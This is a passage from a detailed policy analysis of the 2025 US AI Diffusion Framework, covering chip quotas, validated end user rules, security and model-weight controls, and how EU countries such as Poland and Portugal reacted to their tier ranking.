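The allocation was a total for all three years. A country that used it all in 2025 would have to wait until 2028, unless BIS raised the limit. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count, which favoured countries that had bought early. BIS would count computing power against the allocation when it licensed exports, and it promised to publish a running total for each country. Every application had to include a purchase order or equivalent contract, and BIS would generally license no more than the order specified. That would have made it harder for one company to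 reserve a country's quota without a real purchase. But the allocation was not divided among companies, so a single large buyer could have used up most of it.

Every country started with the same amount, whatever its population. The allocation came to one H100 for roughly every 29,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta. A common limit is simple to administer and spares officials from defending a different number for each government. But it has little to do with how much computing a country's hospitals, banks and universities might need. It is also a poor measure of smuggling risk, since a small country with lax customs could divert 50,000 chips as easily as a large one.

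Each country's limit, equivalent to 50,000 H100s, was far above anything most of the 152 countries planned to build, but it was tiny for Malaysia and India, which each had around 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity planned. For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, according to figures Harithas cites. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip of about 5,000 TPP, so that cluster had about 125 million TPP, less than a sixth of one country's allocation.

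Harithas describes the aim as keeping the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier, which he puts at models trained with 10^26 operations. The country allocation alone could not have guaranteed that. If one buyer obtained all 50,000 H100s and ran them at 40% of their rated speed, a typical rate for large training runs, the chips would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in roughly two months. The quota could limit how far a country went past that mark, but to keep it below the mark, BIS would have needed conditions on how buyers used the chips.

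### Small orders and approved companies

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a page of guidance for exporters, explains that small orders and chips sold to validated end users did not count towards a country's allocation. A country could therefore hold more chips than the 50,000 in its allocation.

The small-order exemption let a company receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence:

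26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s

At Harithas's prices, that is an order worth more than $40 million. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a company could not multiply its allowance by buying through subsidiaries. Covington notes that sellers had to export directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. They also had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer and notify BIS before any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

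The White House said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. That may well be true, but a few very large buyers can place a tiny share of the orders and still take most of the chips.

Purchases under the exemption could exceed a country's quota. If ten unrelated companies in one country each bought 1,700 H100s a year from 2025 to 2027, they would end up with 51,000, slightly more than the country's allocation, without applying for a licence. None of them would have a cluster large enough to compete at the frontier. BIS seems to have worried much more about large clusters than about a country's total. That makes sense if the concern is frontier training, but less sense if it is smuggling, because smugglers could also divert chips from ten small buyers.

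A company that wanted more could apply to become a national validated end user, a status that built on the 2024 data-centre programme and came with a long set of security conditions. An approved company had its own ceiling in the country concerned, which started at 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and reached 5,064 million (320,000 H100s) in 2027. The ceiling rose by the equivalent of 20,000 H100s each quarter until the beginning of 2026, then by 50,000 each quarter. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS set these amounts one generation behind what it thought necessary to train the most advanced models.

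The ceiling applied per company and per country, so a company operating in two countries needed a separate approval for each and had a separate ceiling in each. Three approved companies in the same country could together have had 960,000 H100s by 2027, more than 19 times the country allocation. A country that wanted far more chips than its allocation therefore depended mainly on how many of its companies the United States would approve.

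### What a newer chip does to the quotas

The H100 was about to become an old chip when BIS issued the rule. Harithas gives the performance of Nvidia's next generation, called Blackwell, as 2,250 trillion operations a second. At 16 bits that makes 36,000 TPP, so the country allocation would buy far fewer of them:

790,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 22,000

| Quota | Applies to | TPP | H100s | Blackwell B200s |
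|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption | One company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country allocation | One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| Allocation with government assurances | One country, 2025 to 2027 | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | One company in one country | 633 million | 40,000 | 18,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | One company in one country | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 141,000 |

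Harithas calculates a country allocation of 13,192 for the GB300, the chip expected after that. He also cites an estimate that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years and concludes that the caps would become much more restrictive by 2027 than they first appeared.

As chips get faster, a fixed quota covers fewer of them but the same amount of computing power, since 22,000 B200s can do as much arithmetic as 50,000 H100s. A hospital system that could run its AI services within the quota in 2025 could still run the same services in 2027, probably at lower cost. But the country would fall behind places without a quota. As companies in tier one replaced their chips with faster ones, their total computing power would grow while the middle-tier country's stayed at 790 million TPP. This would matter less to a government that wanted useful AI services than to one that wanted to compete in building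 the best models.

TPP is also an incomplete measure of what a chip can do because it ignores how fast the chip can read from its memory, which often limits how quickly a model can answer users. Chips below the control threshold did not count toward a country's allocation, as Goujon and colleagues note of the H20, so a country could add computing power for everyday services without using any of it.

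BIS planned to review the limits every year with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and could have raised them later. It declined to give figures beyond 2027, citing changes in security needs, the AI industry and geopolitics, so a middle-tier country planning a data centre to last ten or fifteen years knew its quota for only the first three years.

### Limits on the large cloud companies

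Companies based in tier one could apply for universal validated end user status, which let them build data centres in almost any country outside the third tier under a single approval. BIS limited them by share of their own computing power instead of by a fixed amount:

- A company could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside tier one.
- It could place no more than 7% in any single country outside tier one.
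- A company based in the United States also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power at home.

An American company with computing power equal to 2 million H100s would have to keep at least 1 million in the United States. It could place up to 500,000 outside tier one, but no more than 140,000 in any one country there, so it would need at least four middle-tier countries to use its full allowance. The 140,000 limit is nearly three times a middle-tier country's own allocation.

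Because the limit is a percentage, it grows with the company's total computing power. If the American company doubled that total, it could put 280,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, while Malaysia's own allocation stayed at 50,000. Smaller companies gained much less, because a company would need about 714,000 H100-equivalents worldwide before its 7% matched one country's allocation, and very few were near that size in early 2025.

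The percentages mostly preserved the industry's existing distribution of AI data-centre capacity. Harithas cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the United States already had more than half of the world's capacity, and tier one as a whole more than three quarters. Individual companies could still exceed the limits. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which Harithas thinks would probably have taken it over the 7% limit. It could have stayed within the limit by expanding faster in tier one, but that would have required a lot of new investment.

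### Who would own the computing

Suppose two American companies of the size in the example each install their maximum in a middle-tier country, and local companies without special approval use the whole country allocation. The American companies would own 280,000 of the country's 330,000 H100-equivalents, or about 85%. If one local company became a national validated end user and reached its ceiling in 2027, local companies would own 370,000 and the American share would drop to 43%. A country could therefore keep most of its AI computing locally owned, but only if American officials approved a local owner.

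Approval was harder for the local company to get. BIS committed to deciding complete applications for universal status within 30 days, but the same provision set no similar deadline for national status. BIS could also impose extra requirements on a national applicant depending on the country, and might want an agreement with the applicant's government first. Harithas adds that large American cloud companies already had many of the security and compliance systems they needed, so many of the requirements would be routine for them.

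Delay could be decisive because developers usually borrow to build large data centres and expect tenants quickly. A Malaysian owner waiting for approval would have loan payments to make on an empty building. Harithas expects such owners to lease their space to American or other tier-one companies that already had universal status. The owner would keep the land, the building and perhaps the power supply, but the tenant would own the chips and decide whom to serve. Local customers could rent computing from the tenant, though over time they would find it expensive to move their data and software elsewhere.

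The White House openly sought to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Goujon and colleagues infer that one purpose was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could offer enough chips of its own. The ownership rules give some support to the view that the framework was industrial policy, because two equally secure data centres could face different limits depending on where their owners were headquartered.

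But a Japanese or Dutch cloud company could get universal status on the same terms as Microsoft, except that it did not have to keep half its computing power at home or in the United States. The 50% rule therefore makes more sense as an attempt to keep computing in the United States, even if that somewhat disadvantaged the companies that owned it. If BIS had mainly wanted to help American cloud companies sell abroad, it would have had little reason to restrict them more than their foreign competitors.

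The effect on buyers also depended on which rules they had faced before. A university in the United Arab Emirates could now buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without the licence it used to need. A Malaysian company that wanted 10,000 now had to apply for a licence and compete with every other unapproved buyer for the country's quota of 50,000.

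## The security conditions attached to access, and the case for them

To get tens of thousands of chips without drawing on its country's quota, a company outside tier one had to become a validated end user. The conditions for that status are in the 19 numbered paragraphs of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the US export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied these conditions to both universal applicants, such as Microsoft, and national ones.

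Some of the conditions concerned guards and passwords, while others governed whom the company could buy from, invest in or serve. Some were needed to keep chips and models out of Chinese hands, but others did little for that purpose. Distinguishing between them helps to show whether the framework was a security measure or a way to make other countries follow US policy.

### Guarding the building and the model

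BIS required approved data centres to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest standard in the programme through which US government agencies approve cloud services. It added nine more controls from the American catalogue of security measures that FedRAMP draws on. An outside auditor recognised by FedRAMP had to confirm every year that the company complied. BIS named no foreign equivalent, so an operator in Switzerland or India with a certificate from its own authorities would still have needed one of these auditors.

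The building rules barred windows in server rooms and required the company to have either guards on patrol day and night or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The company also had to detect tampering with the hardware and have a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. It had to keep a chain of custody while the chips were in transit to the site and report any theft or loss within 30 days.

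BIS worried at least as much about model weights, the numbers set by training that make up a model. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Companies had to keep the most advanced weights on machines that held no other organisation's data, and to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the whole model through a connection in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow interface, such as one that takes questions and returns answers.

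The six-month test is stricter than it may seem. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the limit is:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second

If a chatbot produces 400 bytes of text a second for each user, about 160 simultaneous users would reach that rate. Almost any commercial service would have needed the narrow interface, which companies already use to sell access to private models.

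The company also had to vet its staff. Nobody who had worked for the Chinese government, army or intelligence services was allowed unescorted access, and anyone who had worked for a Chinese company needed extra checks.

### Chinese suppliers, investors and partners

Paragraph 3 regulated much more of a company's business. Applicants had to show that they no longer depended on advanced AI chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in China or another embargoed country. They also had to stop depending on equipment that the US communications regulator lists as a security threat, including Huawei's and ZTE's.

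The scope of this condition is unclear. The application form included a question about how the company would keep such equipment out of the data centre and its supply chain. But the condition itself is not limited to the data centre, so it might have disqualified a telephone company with Huawei masts.

Validated end users also had to follow the US Treasury's outbound investment rules, which restrict American investment in certain Chinese chip, quantum computing and AI companies. BIS applied these rules to their parents and subsidiaries, whether or not those companies were American. A Malaysian conglomerate that owned an approved data centre, for example, would have had to treat an investment in a Chinese AI start-up as an American company would.

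BIS's ownership rules mostly required disclosure. A company had to report its joint ventures with Chinese companies and any of its shares or debt that they held. If its shares traded mainly on a tier-one stock exchange, it could leave out holdings below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, so the threshold for a company worth $1 billion was 0.1%. A company listed in Kuala Lumpur would have had to report every share that a Chinese company owned. BIS also required that no Chinese owner be able to influence a company, a test it adapted from the manual for American defence contractors.

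### Limits on customers and uses

BIS made approved companies responsible for ensuring that nobody used their chips for censorship, arbitrary surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. The companies could not serve Chinese military or intelligence bodies, or those of any other country whose activities BIS told them posed an unacceptable risk or could enable repression. As worded, the restriction on other countries could cover the host country's own army.

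Without permission from BIS, they also could not train the most advanced closed models outside tier one, or rent out computing for such training to a company based outside tier one, wherever the computers were. Microsoft, for example, would have needed permission to train such a model in Warsaw or to let a Polish developer train one in Texas.

BIS allowed fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, with up to 25% of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would be 5 × 10^25, which 50,000 H100s could perform in about a month at the 40% rate used earlier. Companies in the middle tier could therefore adapt a leading model extensively, but not build one.

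Ordinary customers could still send questions to advanced models or rent chips to run models. BIS added that it would prohibit these services only if it also placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. Few other lines in Supplement No. 10 limited what BIS itself could do.

### Inspection and agreements between governments

BIS kept the half-yearly reports and on-site reviews from the 2024 data-centre programme. Under Supplement No. 10, approved companies also had to file a separate half-yearly chip count that included their parents and subsidiaries, and keep records for five years. National validated end users had to list their current customers in each half-yearly report, but universal ones did not. A Malaysian operator would therefore have had to give the US government its customer list, while an American competitor in the same city would not.

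National applicants also had to explain how they would prove that their chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested timing how quickly the chips replied to secure servers nearby. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within two milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen. The requirement partly met Ansari's objection that the earlier controls gave officials no way to check on chips after a sale.

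BIS could revoke a company's status in one country or worldwide if the company broke the conditions. Supplement No. 10 does not provide for a notice period or an appeal, even though a company might have spent billions of dollars relying on its approval.

Supplement No. 10 also makes national status for companies in the middle tier conditional on an arrangement between their government and the United States, though the main text of the rule says only that BIS may seek assurances before granting the status. If either government later withdrew from the arrangement, BIS could revoke a company's status, so a company that had met every security condition could still lose its supply of chips. BIS could also stop foreign cloud companies with universal status from operating in the company's country.

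The rule does not specify what a government had to promise. According to the White House fact sheet, the arrangements would align a country's "export control, clean energy, and technology security efforts" with those of the United States. BIS wrote only that it "may" grant the larger country allocation in return.

### The control on model weights

BIS also controlled model weights directly, whether or not their holder was a validated end user. It created an entry on its control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the control initially covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, and officials would apply a presumption of denial if the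 recipient was based outside tier one.

Under an exception, companies from tier-one countries could keep the weights anywhere outside tier three if the site met the FedRAMP, weight-protection and staff-vetting conditions. Google could therefore have run its best model in a secure building in Warsaw, while a Polish company with an equally secure building there would almost certainly have failed to get a licence for the same weights.

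To cover models trained abroad, BIS wrote another foreign direct product rule. It in effect treated a model's weights as the product of the data centre where they were trained, so the weights came under American jurisdiction if the data centre contained advanced chips that were subject to it. An Emirati laboratory that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi would have needed an American licence to copy the model to its own servers in Riyadh. Gibson Dunn calls the rule's scope "breathtaking" and doubts whether foreign developers would have learned of it, let alone accepted it.

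None of this applied to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Open models could also raise the threshold for closed ones, because BIS did not control a closed model if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. If the best open model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would have been exempt, even though it exceeded the original threshold. A Chinese laboratory could therefore in principle have loosened the American control by releasing a better open model.

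*The Parting Blow*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains a further test for models built on open ones. The control applied only if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the best open model, whichever was higher. The 25% limit was the higher one if that model had used more than 10^26 operations. At 2 × 10^26, for example, it was 5 × 10^25.

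The exemption for closed models worked less well if open developers became more efficient. BIS's press release described the exempt models as "less powerful" than the best open model, but the rule compared models by the number of operations used to train them. If an open model matched a closed one with a tenth of the training operations, the closed model would seem exempt under the press release's wording but might still be covered by the rule.

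In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) raise a more basic objection to measuring danger by operations. They argue that American officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, so computing power gradually became the objective instead of a stand-in for it. They point out that the Ukrainian military runs AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models on modest hardware. This is a good argument against treating 10^26 operations as a general measure of military danger, but it has less force against BIS's narrower worry that very capable general models could help amateurs make biological weapons. For that purpose, BIS called training computation a "reasonable proxy", and officials could at least check it before a model went abroad.

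### The case for the framework

The security argument starts from the fact that nobody can recover a stolen model. A government can trace a missing crate of chips and perhaps get it back, but a thief can copy a model's weights to another country in minutes, so the owner has to protect them before a theft. The owner loses money if a competitor steals the model, but most of the harm falls on others if a terrorist group or a hostile army uses it. The owner will therefore probably spend too little on guarding against such attackers. Countries that compete for data centres also have a reason to keep their own rules light.

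No international body offered a security standard for data centres. The United States could set one because buyers everywhere wanted American chips. It required the same protection from Microsoft as from a company in Jakarta. On this view, the framework came close to what Snidal described as benign hegemony exercised by coercion.

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim 2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, presents the rule as an attempt to meet three aims that seem to conflict: keeping the United States and its key partners ahead in AI, managing security risks, and spreading the benefits. Heim explains that the rule used computing power as a "strategic leverage point". A ban on exports would stop the benefits from spreading, and unrestricted sales would leave security to each owner. The United States could pursue all three aims by attaching conditions to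 sales, as long as buyers had no comparable supplier. If that advantage was temporary, the United States also had a reason to set the standard early.

Officials also argued that the framework made the rules more predictable for buyers. Since 2023, a company in the Gulf had needed a licence, and officials had published no limit on what they would approve. Now it could look up its country's quota and the requirements for exceeding it. BIS called the figures for 2025 to 2027 a "three-year roadmap". Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that the rule gave partners and industry "greater clarity". Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, spoke of "responsible diffusion" of the technology, and his agency promised chips and models to foreign companies that accepted the security measures.

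The argument had supporters outside the administration. In April 2025, when the rule's future was in doubt, CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, endorsed the rule's core security objectives and warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. But it acknowledged "substantial concern among international partners" about the framework's complexity, and urged officials not to write more rules than they could enforce.

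I see no reason to doubt that the security problem was real, and the case for a common standard is strong. The promise of predictability is less convincing. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* also considers offering countries assured access to frontier AI in return for security commitments, and lists trust in American assurances as a major obstacle. The framework did little to build that trust, since BIS could change the quotas and revoke a company's status. Even the provision protecting ordinary use of American models was only a regulation. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in June 2026 BIS ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models.

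### Which conditions protected chips and which secured alignment

Critics of the framework usually objected to the United States using its control over chips to direct other countries' trade and foreign policy, not to guards or audits. Gibson Dunn's lawyers, who advised clients to prepare for the rule, expected the conditions to push middle-tier countries towards the American position on China and eventually towards American technology and standards. Goujon and colleagues at Rhodium Group inferred that this was one of the aims. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that wants American AI to win markets abroad, welcomed the same effect, saying companies would align with the American ecosystem and "disentangle from the Chinese ecosystem" to get chips.

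One way to judge whether a condition protected chips is to ask whether an official would still want it if China stopped selling AI technology abroad. Smuggling and theft would still be dangers, but there would be no Chinese competitor to exclude.

| Condition | Main effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, shipping checks, chip counts and location tests | Protection | They make theft and smuggling harder or easier to detect |
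| FedRAMP High and isolated weights | Protection | They apply whoever the thief is, though BIS could have accepted equivalent foreign audits |
| Staff vetting and disclosure of Chinese ownership | Protection | They address ways for an outsider to gain influence over the site |
| Customer lists | Protection, unevenly applied | They help to find hidden Chinese users, but universal companies did not have to report them |
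| Removal of Chinese networking equipment | Both | It could let an intruder in, but its removal also costs Chinese suppliers sales |
| Removal of Chinese AI chips | Alignment | A Huawei chip does not make the Nvidia chip beside it easier to steal |
| US outbound investment rules | Alignment | They govern where a company puts its money, not who can reach its chips |
| Human rights limits | Neither | They restrict harmful uses by any government |
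| No frontier training outside tier one | Alignment | It applied even to a site that met every security standard |
| Government assurances | Both | Export enforcement reduces smuggling, but clean energy does not |

The supplier and investment conditions are easier to defend than their critics usually allow, because a company that buys half its chips from Huawei, or whose parent has large investments in China, may find it hard to refuse Chinese requests for favours. But BIS already had a more direct remedy in the ownership test and the duty to disclose Chinese partners, and could have refused applicants whose ties looked dangerous. Instead it applied American investment policy to all applicants, including those with no suspicious ties.

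The ban on frontier training is harder to classify because officials had two reasons for it. They wanted to stop Chinese developers from renting computers abroad, and Sullivan said openly that they also wanted to keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and its close allies. A narrower rule, such as the one BIS issued in November 2026, could have served the first purpose. That rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), but it does not stop a Polish company from training its own model. The broader ban of 2025 makes sense only if the second purpose mattered too.

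The human rights conditions do not fit either side of the argument well. They did nothing to protect chips, but they also gave the United States no obvious commercial advantage. Most governments have signed treaties against the abuses the conditions covered, but BIS would decide what counted as an abuse. A government that accepted the principle might still have objected to an American trade agency judging its police.

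BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet the FedRAMP, weight-protection and staff-vetting conditions, but the supplier and investment conditions applied from the general compliance date of 15 May 2025. The extra time had a practical reason, since an operator cannot rebuild and certify a data centre in four months. But it meant that a company could have gained approval in the summer of 2025 after giving up its Chinese chips and only promising to meet the later security conditions.

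## January to May 2025: how allies reacted to their ranking

In public, European governments objected to the framework's list of countries but said very little about its guards, audits and supplier rules. On 13 January, the day the United States issued the rule, the EU commissioners for technology and trade responded in a *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. They were "concerned" about restrictions on "selected EU Member States", and argued that selling the EU chips "without limitations" was in America's economic and security interest. They described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". They did not threaten to retaliate or ask for anything on behalf of the hundred or more capped countries outside the EU.

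### The single-market objection

The EU is a customs union, so its members charge a common tariff at the outer border and run no routine customs checks between themselves. A machine that clears customs in Hamburg can go on to Vienna like any German product. In *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have*, a Euronews article, Davies asks what would happen if a buyer brought chips into Germany, which was in tier one, and then took them to Austria, which was not.

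A lorry carrying chips between EU countries in different tiers would cross the border as before, because European customs officers do not enforce American export law. But the company moving the chips would need an American licence or an exemption for a trip that EU law treats much like one from Hamburg to Munich. The customs union could keep working in that sense, but companies would have to apply American controls at an internal border that their governments had abolished.

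The framework would probably have had a larger effect on where companies built. A developer choosing between two EU countries normally compares land, electricity and network connections. Now it also had to consider which of the two Washington had allowed to get chips.

The caps also posed a problem for the supercomputers that EU member states buy jointly for researchers across the EU. According to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025), five of the nine commissioned by January 2025 were in capped countries, and three more were planned for Greece, Poland and Hungary, which were also capped. Greece and Luxembourg were also due to host two of the first "AI factories", which offer companies and researchers computing suited to AI. The caps did not affect chips already installed, but Holger Hoos, a German computer scientist, pointed out that an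 AI factory needs upgrading within about three years.

American officials could have answered that they ranked EU countries individually because each government grants and enforces its own export licences. Davies notes that some members have controls that the EU as a whole lacks. Chips that entered through Germany could therefore leave the EU through a member with weaker enforcement. This worry is reasonable for some countries, but it is hard to see how it applied to Luxembourg. Hoos said he could not imagine a reason for exempting Germany and not Luxembourg.

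The European Parliament debated the US export controls on AI chips on 11 February. In a question to the Commission, members said that the US decision challenged the single market and jeopardised the EU's common approach to AI, according to the Parliament's briefing for the session, *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). The debate was scheduled without a resolution, so the Parliament did not vote on a position.

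The Commission meanwhile sought a joint response from the 27 governments. *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025) reports that the Commission was collecting written comments for a single reply to BIS and had asked governments to tell it about their own talks with Washington. The ten favoured members had less reason to object, since the ranking gave them an advantage in attracting data centres. Hoos warned them against complacency, because the Trump administration could extend the restrictions to them too.

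On 19 February Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior European Commission trade official, appeared before the European Parliament's trade committee. Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy* describes members as surprised and even annoyed at how little he could tell them. Rubinacci said the United States "has simply not given us an explanation for their choice". He wanted a negotiated solution, but talks were on hold while American officials waited for a decision on AI policy. Members also asked about responding to Trump's tariffs with the EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law that allows it to retaliate against economic pressure. Rubinacci said it was too early to discuss using it.

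### Poland

Poland had particular reason to expect a place in tier one. It hosts American soldiers, sent troops to Afghanistan and Iraq, and buys American weapons on a very large scale, including 32 F-35 fighter jets. Polish officials could fairly ask why the United States would trust Poland with these weapons but not with unlimited AI chips. Two days after the rule appeared, Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in ‘second tier’* (2025) pointed out that the ranking put Poland in the same group as Mongolia and Nigeria.

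Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs, called the decision "incomprehensible" and said that the United States should treat all EU countries alike. He told reporters that it was "a bad signal" because it showed that the American administration did not understand that it had a loyal ally. PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025) also reports that a deputy foreign minister raised the matter with the American ambassador the same day.

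President Andrzej Duda, from the rival political camp, was just as unhappy. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) translates his complaint that Poland was in a "second basket" of countries that Washington did not regard as its most trusted friends. Jarosław Królewski, who runs a Polish AI company, said it might be the greatest betrayal by an ally since the Second World War.

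Dariusz Standerski, Gawkowski's deputy, told Polish radio that Poland was using less than 10% of its limit on US AI chips. He said the limit would not halt the development of AI in Poland that year or the next, but he called it a long-term problem (Notes from Poland, 2025).

The 10% figure needs some care. PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), an analysis from a Polish foreign policy institute, estimates that Poland had about 5,000 advanced chips, mostly in universities and research centres:

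5,000 ÷ 50,000 = 10%

But those 5,000 chips were already installed and did not count toward the quota, so Poland had used none of it and could have bought ten times its existing stock.

The government's spending plans would not obviously have taken Poland over the limit either. Gawkowski had just announced an AI fund of 4.5 billion zloty (a little over €1 billion) for 2025. At the $25,000 per H100 implied by Harithas's figures, the whole fund would have bought about 44,000 chips, leaving nothing for buildings, electricity or staff. The newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza noted that much of the money was EU funding that Poland was going to spend anyway, and that not all of it was for AI.

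The ranking initially hurt Poland's standing much more than its supply of chips. In the Polish Information Technology Society's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), three technology industry bodies conceded that the limits did not affect any specific AI project at the time, but they called the ranking a serious blow to Poles' belief that they were close allies of the United States.

However, the uncertainty did some practical harm. Standerski complained that the limits ran only to 2027 and that a new administration might "arrange the world completely differently", which made it hard to plan public purchases several years ahead. Even a country that never reached its quota would have had this problem.

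Polish officials took their case to the Trump administration. Gawkowski raised it with Vice President JD Vance at the AI summit in Paris in February. In March, as Erling reported for Reuters, Standerski said the Biden administration had been unable to give "a specific reason" for Poland's rank. He described talks with the Trump administration as "very constructive" and saw "a big chance" of Poland moving up to tier one. The United States withdrew the framework in May. According to Polskie Radio's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025), Gawkowski responded by pointing to his government's lobbying and calling Washington's willingness to listen to allies a positive sign.

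### Where the quota could have hurt

A country's existing stock of chips is a poor guide to how many it would need if someone built a large data centre there. The data centre estimates below use Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, excluding cooling. They are upper estimates because they assume that all of the capacity goes to AI chips, when in practice some would go to other uses.

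| Chips or project | Approximate H100-equivalents | Compared with one country's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed in Poland, January 2025 | 5,000 | One tenth |
| Alps, Switzerland's national supercomputer | 10,800 | One fifth |
| Capacity that Merlin cut from its Lisbon data centre (72 MW) | 58,000 | Slightly more |
| One planned EU "gigafactory" | At least 100,000 | At least twice |
| Start Campus data centre at Sines, Portugal (1.2 GW) | 960,000 | 19 times |
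| Data centres planned in Malaysia, and about the same in India (3 GW each) | 2,400,000 | 48 times |

Portugal's national supercomputer had about 130 AI chips, and Rui Oliveira, who directs the computing centre that runs it, said that a Portuguese purchase of 1,000 H100s would be "all over the media". He was more worried about a map on which Portugal stood out from all its neighbours. In ECO News' *US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal’s chip purchases* (April 2025), he predicted great damage to the country's reputation, with commercial consequences beyond the chips themselves.

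Some sign of those consequences appeared within weeks. Merlin Properties, a Spanish developer, cut the planned capacity of its data centre near Lisbon to a third. Its chief executive told shareholders that it had taken 72 megawatts out of Portugal and added 78 in Madrid. ECO News' *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI Gigafactory* (2025) presents this as an effect of the American restrictions. The chief executive gave no reason in the quoted remark, and the company may have had other reasons for preferring Madrid. But the shift is what one would expect if investors took the ranking seriously. Portugal had by then bought almost nothing that counted towards its quota.

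The Commission also planned to support at least five gigafactories, which were larger projects with more than 100,000 advanced chips each, and a Portuguese industry association was trying to organise a bid. A Commission source told ECO News that access to chips was one of the "relevant practical considerations" for any large project, though it did not stop anyone from applying.

These projects would still have been possible under the quota, because approved companies could exceed it. But they would have depended on American approvals that a Spanish competitor did not need, putting Portuguese developers at a disadvantage when looking for tenants and loans.

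Switzerland was closer to its limit than Poland. CH++, a Swiss group that promotes science and technology, calculated that the allocation would cover about 16,500 of the latest chips and the 20 largest Swiss companies could easily use 60% of it. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* reports that the national supercomputing centre had enough chips for the moment but was worried about an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, years for which BIS had published no quotas.

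### Consultation and the missing explanation

When the White House announced the framework, it said it had engaged with allies, partners, companies and members of Congress over the previous ten months. Gawkowski's ministry told PAP that nobody had ever consulted it, and Gawkowski said the United States had not informed Poland of the decision.

These accounts do not strictly contradict each other. American officials may have talked to Polish diplomats or export-control officers without involving the digital ministry, or they may have consulted other partners. Virkkunen and Šefčovič said on the day of publication that they had "already shared" their concerns with the Biden administration. So the Commission had learned of the plan and objected before publication, though perhaps only in the preceding days, when press reports of the country limits were circulating.

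At best, however, this was weak consultation. The United States divided the EU despite the Commission's objections. American officials then promised Poland talks at "political and technical levels", and BIS accepted comments from anyone until 15 May, but they had already published the list. Senator Ted Cruz made a similar complaint in Washington, saying that officials had drafted the rule in secret (Digitimes, 2025).

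Washington's failure to explain the ranking did at least as much damage as the lack of notice. In March, ECO News asked the American embassy in Lisbon why Portugal was not on the trusted list. The embassy had "nothing to share" and suggested submitting a comment. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss economics minister, said that he first needed to understand whether Washington was worried about security or wanted to slow Switzerland's development. When a Swiss newspaper asked him whether the United States had put Switzerland on the trusted list and then removed it, he avoided the question, according to Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland*.

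People in the lower-ranked countries had to guess why they had been placed there. ECO News thought Portugal's rank was mainly due to its closeness to China, since the Chinese state had large holdings in Portuguese energy companies and banks. Yet Portugal had in effect banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2023, going further than most EU members. Lithuania got the same rank, though it had been openly hostile to Beijing and friendly to Taiwan. LRT's *US excludes Lithuania from AI chip partners, imposes export controls* (2025) suggests that Lithuania was ranked lower because companies in the Baltic states had re-exported sanctioned goods to Russia. The head of a Lithuanian industry association thought the country might be too small a market.

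The Russian explanation fits Harithas's inference that the United States looked at how well countries enforced export controls. If correct, it would also have given Lithuania something to work on. Lukas Savickas, the economy minister, seemed to want that when he asked where his country had "made mistakes" and promised to fix whatever could be fixed, but the framework set no standard for Lithuania to meet.

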